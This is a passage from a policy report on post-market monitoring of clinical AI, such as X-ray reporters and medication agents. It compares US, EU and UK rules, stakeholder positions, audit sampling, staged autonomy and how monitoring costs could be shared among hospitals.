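It also covers only examinations that use ionising radiation. Retinal photographs, ultrasound and MRI use none, so these regulations would not stop a British clinic from using an autonomous eye test like IDx-DR. Patients who have those examinations depend on device law.

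Stricter device rules took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. They require manufacturers, not hospitals, to run a surveillance system, follow a written plan, report serious incidents within 15 days and look for trends. Like the similar EU rules, they require periodic surveillance and incident reports but no real-time monitor.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test how to assess new kinds of medical AI. FAMOS, the monitoring platform tested at two NHS sites, was in the programme's first group of products. The Airlock imposes no duties on other companies, but it provides evidence for future rules. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, notes that a review by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare drew on the programme.

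The current reform proposals come from the Commission. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* describes it as an independent, non-statutory group that advises the agency. Its call for evidence received 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents did not think the current framework was sufficient and 65% wanted more done on post-market surveillance. People who answer such calls usually have a stake in the subject, so the percentages don't measure public or professional opinion as a whole.

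The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, as announced in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The recommendations are advisory, so manufacturers will have no new duties until the government or the MHRA turns them into rules.

### One fault under each set of rules

The earlier example of a failing X-ray product shows how much these rules differ in practice. A fault cuts the software's sensitivity from 99% to 90%, so it clears about 100 more abnormal images for every 10,000 patients. The last column is a judgement of what each rule would probably achieve.

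| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Type of monitoring | Would it reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US incident reporting | Binding | Incident reports | Only after someone links a harmed patient to a wrong report |
| FDA's monitoring plan | Draft guidance | Whatever the manufacturer proposes | Yes, if the plan includes re-reading cleared images |
| EU device law | Binding | Periodic surveillance and incident reports | Possibly by the next safety report, if the manufacturer measures misses |
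| EU AI Act | Adopted; applies to devices from August 2028 | Logs, human oversight and surveillance | Not from the logs alone, but they could help find the affected patients |
| UK device law | Binding | Periodic surveillance and incident reports | About the same as EU device law |
| UK radiation rules | Binding | A person evaluates every image | Probably, if radiologists read the images and someone counts their disagreements with the AI |

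A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would see those 10,000 patients in about three months. A yearly safety report could arrive long after that, and because it would cover every hospital that uses the product, a fault at one site might barely change the totals.

None of these rules sets a maximum miss rate for cleared images, a deadline for answering an alarm, or a number of cases for experts to re-read. A hospital that wants those protections has to negotiate them with its supplier. The contract should give the hospital access to the model's scores, notice of every update, logs kept for more than six months, and the right to suspend automatic reports without penalty.

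## Whether monitors should be compulsory

A large hospital might win those protections in a contract, but a small one may have little bargaining power, which is one reason to put the protections in law. FDA's two requests for comment drew replies from most of the groups such a law would affect. RAPS's *GenAI*, published by a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments on the second request alone. Most published positions support having someone check clinical AI after it goes on sale, but they differ on whether that needs new rules and for which products.

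### What each group proposes

Fang and colleagues, the Stanford team behind EMM, come closest to proposing a legal duty. They want policymakers to consider requiring suppliers to enable performance monitoring as a condition of deployment. Because suppliers are often reluctant to reveal how their models work, the team suggests that an independent body may need to oversee this, such as the American College of Radiology through its accreditation scheme. The word "enable" is vague, so a supplier might claim to comply by exporting its model's scores and leaving each hospital to build the monitor.

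Dolin and colleagues argue that tests with stated error rates should become a standard part of clinical AI. They write for machine learning researchers and do not draft a law. They also leave out language models, so they offer no method for supervising an agent. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2025) similarly says that continuous monitoring for drift "should be standard practice", with set triggers for retesting a product.

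Manufacturers mostly want FDA to rely on existing quality-system rules, which require makers of all medical devices to gather feedback, handle complaints and control faulty products. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the trade association AdvaMed, which says the answer is "not to build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI". Olympus, which makes endoscopes, says manufacturers already assess device logs and complaints. But the Health Innovation Alliance, which also prefers the existing framework, accepts mandatory post-sale studies of high-risk devices.

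The American Hospital Association (2025), which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, wants monitoring requirements to increase with risk, from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance. It would make suppliers responsible for monitoring, with set performance measures and thresholds for further checks, and require them to keep users informed. It would exempt decision-support tools whose recommendations a clinician reviews independently.

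*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, from the Paragon Health Institute, an American health policy think tank, proposes a narrower, voluntary scheme. It covers only devices that pose a medium or high risk of harm and can produce different outputs from the same input, whether the input is repeated immediately or months later. Devices that keep learning after sale would undergo their original tests again at lengthening intervals. For devices with built-in randomness, such as those based on language models, hospitals would pool error reports in a registry. Paragon expects manufacturers to join partly because they fear lawsuits.

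This filter would include a medication agent but could exclude an AI that reports on X-rays. A fixed neural network that always gives the same answer for the same image is predictable in Paragon's sense, even if it misses every nodule behind a rib. Repeating the original tests on stored images would not reveal the effect of a new scanner.

### Arguments for a duty

The manufacturers' position depends heavily on complaints, and high autonomy removes the people most likely to complain. The quality rules also cover surveillance after sale but, as the manufacturers describe them, set no requirement for how often to check for missed disease.

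Incident reports have the same weakness, and the reporting form adds another. The American Hospital Association points out that FDA's reporting tool has categories only for malfunction, injury and death. A wrong "normal" report from software running as designed doesn't fit well into any of these until the patient is harmed. The association suggests adding fields for the model's stability and for differences between its training data and its patients. Existing controls also depend on companies following them. According to RAPS, complaint handling is among the most common problems FDA inspectors have recorded under the revised quality rules, which took effect in February 2026. That finding covers all medical devices, so it may not reflect AI companies.

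Both the hospitals and the Stanford team argue that buyers can't inspect closed products. This supports a law requiring suppliers to disclose information, but not one requiring them to run a monitor. A hospital can re-read a sample of the images a product cleared without seeing inside the product. For other checks, the hospital needs the model's scores, notice of updates and a clear statement of which patients and machines the product is intended for.

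### Objections and replies

No published study appears to show that monitoring clinical AI improves patients' outcomes, so a legislator could reasonably hesitate to require it. The rules for medical laboratories are a partial precedent for doing so. The College of American Pathologists (2025) says that US laboratories must run quality control at least daily when a test is in use and verify its calibration every six months. Laboratories that the College accredits must also prove their accuracy at least twice a year, usually on external samples. The College considers this timetable suitable for AI devices too. However, it warns that an AI product can pass an external test and still fail on local patients, so the precedent supports checks on a hospital's own cases more than a fixed national test. The lack of outcome evidence is also a weaker objection to requiring an audit sample, which measures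 the miss rate directly, than to requiring a real-time monitor, which is worth its cost only if it changes what happens to patients.

False alarms are a second objection, and Fang and colleagues concede that unnecessary warnings can outweigh the gains where disease is rare. A law that set a minimum catch rate but no limit on alarms would make this worse, because a supplier could comply by flagging everything. A duty that sets both limits avoids this, and an audit sample doesn't interrupt anyone's work with alarms. RSNA (2025) adds that apparent drift often has a simpler cause, such as a new scanner whose file labels the software doesn't recognise. An alarm is still useful in such cases, because the patient may get a wrong result whatever the cause.

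Small hospitals may be unable to afford monitoring. The American Hospital Association says that some rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor AI and that many have not adopted it for that reason. The American College of Radiology (2026) says that US radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for monitoring and that most practices have to rely on manufacturers' assurances.

Sharing an audit would reduce this burden. Suppose 20 small hospitals use the same X-ray reporter and together re-read 1,600 cleared images a year. Each would read 80, which takes less than three hours at two minutes an image. The combined sample could reveal a fault in the product, but it could easily hide a fault at one hospital. If one site's miss rate rose from 0.5% to 4%, the expected total across all 20 would rise only from 8 misses to about 11, which could be chance. That site's 80 images would contain three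 or more misses about 60% of the time after the fault, and less than 1% of the time before it. Hospitals that share an audit should therefore examine each site's results as well as the total.

A compulsory monitor could also create false reassurance if managers treat compliance as proof of safety. Publishing measured results with their uncertainty could reduce this risk. A hospital that found no misses in 80 images would have to state that the true miss rate could still be as high as 3.7%. The American College of Radiology recommends that, before a hospital signs a contract, the public be able to see summaries of monitoring plans and results for the products discussed below.

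The last objection is that requiring monitors could delay the adoption of clinical AI. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the software company Harrison.ai cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and says AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. Where nobody is free to read an X-ray, the alternative to imperfect software may be a long wait. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools.

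Harrison.ai's figures came from a campaign about assistive software. The company had asked FDA to exempt some radiology products from review before sale if the manufacturer already had clearance for a similar one. In return, manufacturers would monitor performance and sell only to sites that train their users and identify which of them are qualified to interpret images without the software. A monitoring duty limited to high-autonomy systems would not delay assistive products.

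A duty to monitor might even shorten the wait for clearance of autonomous products. The American Hospital Association suggests that suppliers with detailed monitoring plans should need fewer separate clearances, but FDA has been cautious about this exchange. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency refused Harrison.ai's exemption petition in April 2026, partly because of the limits of monitoring after sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the refusal letter, in which FDA wrote that an earlier clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in developing such devices. Four months later, FDA raised the idea of exchanging monitoring for fewer clearances again in its paper on generative AI, so the question remains open.

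### Four ways to write the duty

A law could specify a monitoring technique, set a performance standard for the monitor, require an audit sample, or let a product gain autonomy in stages as evidence accumulates. The table uses invented numbers to apply each option to software that reports normal X-rays and to an agent that adjusts heart failure medication.

| Form of duty | Normal-X-ray reporter | Medication agent |
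|---|---|---|
| Named technique | An out-of-distribution detector checks every image | Fixed rules check every proposed dose |
| Performance standard | The monitor catches 80% of significant misses and flags at most 5% of correct reports | The monitor catches 95% of harmful changes in simulated cases and flags at most 5% of safe ones |
| Audit sample | Radiologists re-read randomly chosen cleared images | Physicians check randomly chosen changes against the full record and later blood tests |
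| Staged autonomy | A radiologist approves every report until the measured miss rate is low enough | The agent first drafts changes, then makes low-risk ones alone, then others |

A requirement to use a named technique is the easiest to inspect, because an official only has to check that the technique is running. But it can commit hospitals to a weak method. A detector of unfamiliar images would stop a knee X-ray but not the image with the nodule behind the rib, and dose rules would stop a tenfold overdose but miss the case of the patient with the potassium salt. A law that named EMM would have required a monitor that caught only about a fifth of missed brain bleeds. The College of American Pathologists also notes that different kinds of model may need different monitoring. Naming a technique makes most sense for a few limits that designers can define in advance, such as a maximum dose, an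 age range or a rule that no report goes out if the monitor stops responding.

A performance standard lets suppliers choose their method but is difficult to verify. Suppose an X-ray monitor catches 90% of significant misses, and its supplier has to prove that it catches more than 80%. Testers would need more than 80 known misses for a good chance of proving it. Collecting those would take more than two and a half years' output from all five sites in the NHS trial of Annalise CXR. An independent laboratory could build such a collection once and test every product on it. RSNA already maintains expert-labelled image collections with hidden test portions. For the agent's monitor, testers can plant errors in simulated patients, but real errors may be harder to catch.

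A standard that applies only to the monitor can also favour the less safe system. Suppose one product makes 100 errors in 10,000 reports and its monitor catches 90% of them, so 10 wrong reports reach patients. A second product makes 10 errors in the same number of reports and its monitor catches half, so 5 reach patients. The second system is safer, but it would fail a standard requiring monitors to catch 80% of errors. A better standard would limit the harmful errors that reach patients despite the monitor.

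An audit sample measures this directly, works with closed products and lets suppliers change their methods freely, but it is too slow to protect each patient. The delay matters less for the imaging product, because a radiologist who finds a missed nodule a few weeks later can often still recall the patient in time. A wrong dose of spironolactone can do serious harm within days, so the agent also needs checks before each dose change.

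The law would have to require fresh readings of the images, not just comparison with existing records. The American College of Radiology (2025) runs a national registry, Assess-AI, that compares AI outputs with radiologists' reports. That method works for assistive products but not for images that no radiologist has read.

Utah already grants autonomy in stages. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA is exploring a related idea, with tests modelled on how clinicians train and earn credentials. A product would first pass benchmarks of knowledge and safety, then show that it works in realistic conditions, for example in a silent run. Some hospitals do something similar when they buy imaging AI. The American College of Radiology describes a three-to-six-month process in which a product moves from stored cases with known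 answers to limited clinical use and then to full use.

The evidence required at each stage should depend on the possible harm. By the same arithmetic as for missed X-rays, showing that fewer than 0.1% of the agent's proposals are harmful requires reviewing about 3,000 and finding none harmful, which takes 60 days at 50 proposals a day. But if only 2% of those proposals involve the most dangerous drugs, reviewers will have checked just 60 such proposals, and the harmful rate for those drugs could still be nearly 5%. The agent should therefore gain autonomy separately for each group of drugs.

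Updates complicate this, because the evidence comes from the version reviewers tested. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that many products rely on another company's AI, which may change after the product is on sale. An agent that had to repeat 3,000 reviews after every update might spend most of its time under supervision. A regulator could accept a shorter retest for minor updates, as long as a poor result returned the agent to the previous stage.

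Staged autonomy and a continuing audit sample work best together. Staging limits harm while there is little evidence, and the audit keeps producing labels after clinicians stop reviewing every case. For both products, a few named rules could then cover the errors that should be caught before an audit would find them.

### Autonomy or severity as the trigger

Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, links more extensive monitoring to a high degree of autonomy. The American Hospital Association and the Health Innovation Alliance base their approaches on risk, though the Alliance also says that human involvement lowers risk. FDA's two-axis scale for generative AI combines autonomy with severity of harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach but wants FDA to refine it.

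The two axes are autonomy, which determines how many errors reach patients, and severity, which is how much harm each one does. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases and a clinician who reviews its work catches eight of the errors. Two errors then reach patients, compared with 10 if nobody reviews the work. An agent that moves routine appointments has high autonomy but can do little harm. A brain bleed detector can miss a fatal condition, but a radiologist still reads every scan. The case for a compulsory audit and fallback is strongest where an output takes effect without review and could cause serious harm, as with both products in the table.

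A clinician's signature alone should not exempt a product from the monitor requirement. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn of a clear risk that people stop exercising judgement and approve whatever the AI suggests. If a signature were enough, a supplier could avoid the requirement by having a doctor approve hundreds of reports an hour. The exemption should depend on whether the clinician has the time and information to notice an error.

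Classifying an agent by its intended use when it goes on sale may not be enough either. Arnold & Porter report FDA's concern that a system may become more directive over a long conversation, and that patients are less able than professionals to judge its answers. An agent that begins by explaining a drug might end by telling the patient to stop taking it. A regulator would have to look at what the agent does in conversations, including those meant only to give information.

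### Who should carry the duty and pay for it

Reed and colleagues argue that no single organisation in an AI supply chain has all the relevant information. The developer knows the model's limits but not how others will use it, and users who know the setting may not know those limits. They would keep the user primarily responsible but give developers and integrators duties that match their knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Their study covers online platforms, data protection, financial services and the EU's AI Act, so this report extends their argument by applying it to healthcare.

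On that principle, the supplier should release the model's scores, announce updates and build the checks that need access to the model. The hospital should control the fallback, because only its staff can take over the work, and it should report changes in its scanners and patients. An independent body should select the audit cases, because a supplier could avoid the difficult ones. That body should also hold the hidden tests and compare hospitals. For the medication agent, the company that provides the underlying language model should also have to announce changes, because the agent's supplier may not otherwise notice them.

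The American College of Radiology proposed something close to this in its comments on Harrison.ai's petition. Exempted products would have to work with a national registry, and manufacturers could sell them only to sites that agreed by contract to take part. FDA refused the petition, so the proposal never took effect. The College runs one such registry and represents radiologists, whose work autonomous software could replace. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but they are reasons to allow more than one registry and to have people outside radiology help govern them.

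If suppliers pay for monitoring, they will probably pass much of the cost on to hospitals through higher prices, as the American Hospital Association says has often happened with FDA's application fees. A charge for each case would at least spread the cost. Suppose an audit requires 1,600 re-reads at $10 each, or $16,000 in total. A small hospital whose software clears 2,500 images a year would pay $6.40 an image if it ran the audit alone. If 20 such hospitals shared the audit, each would pay 32 cents an image. The association also suggests grants and technical help for hospitals that lack the staff. This support would matter even with a shared audit, because each hospital still needs someone who can respond to a bad result.
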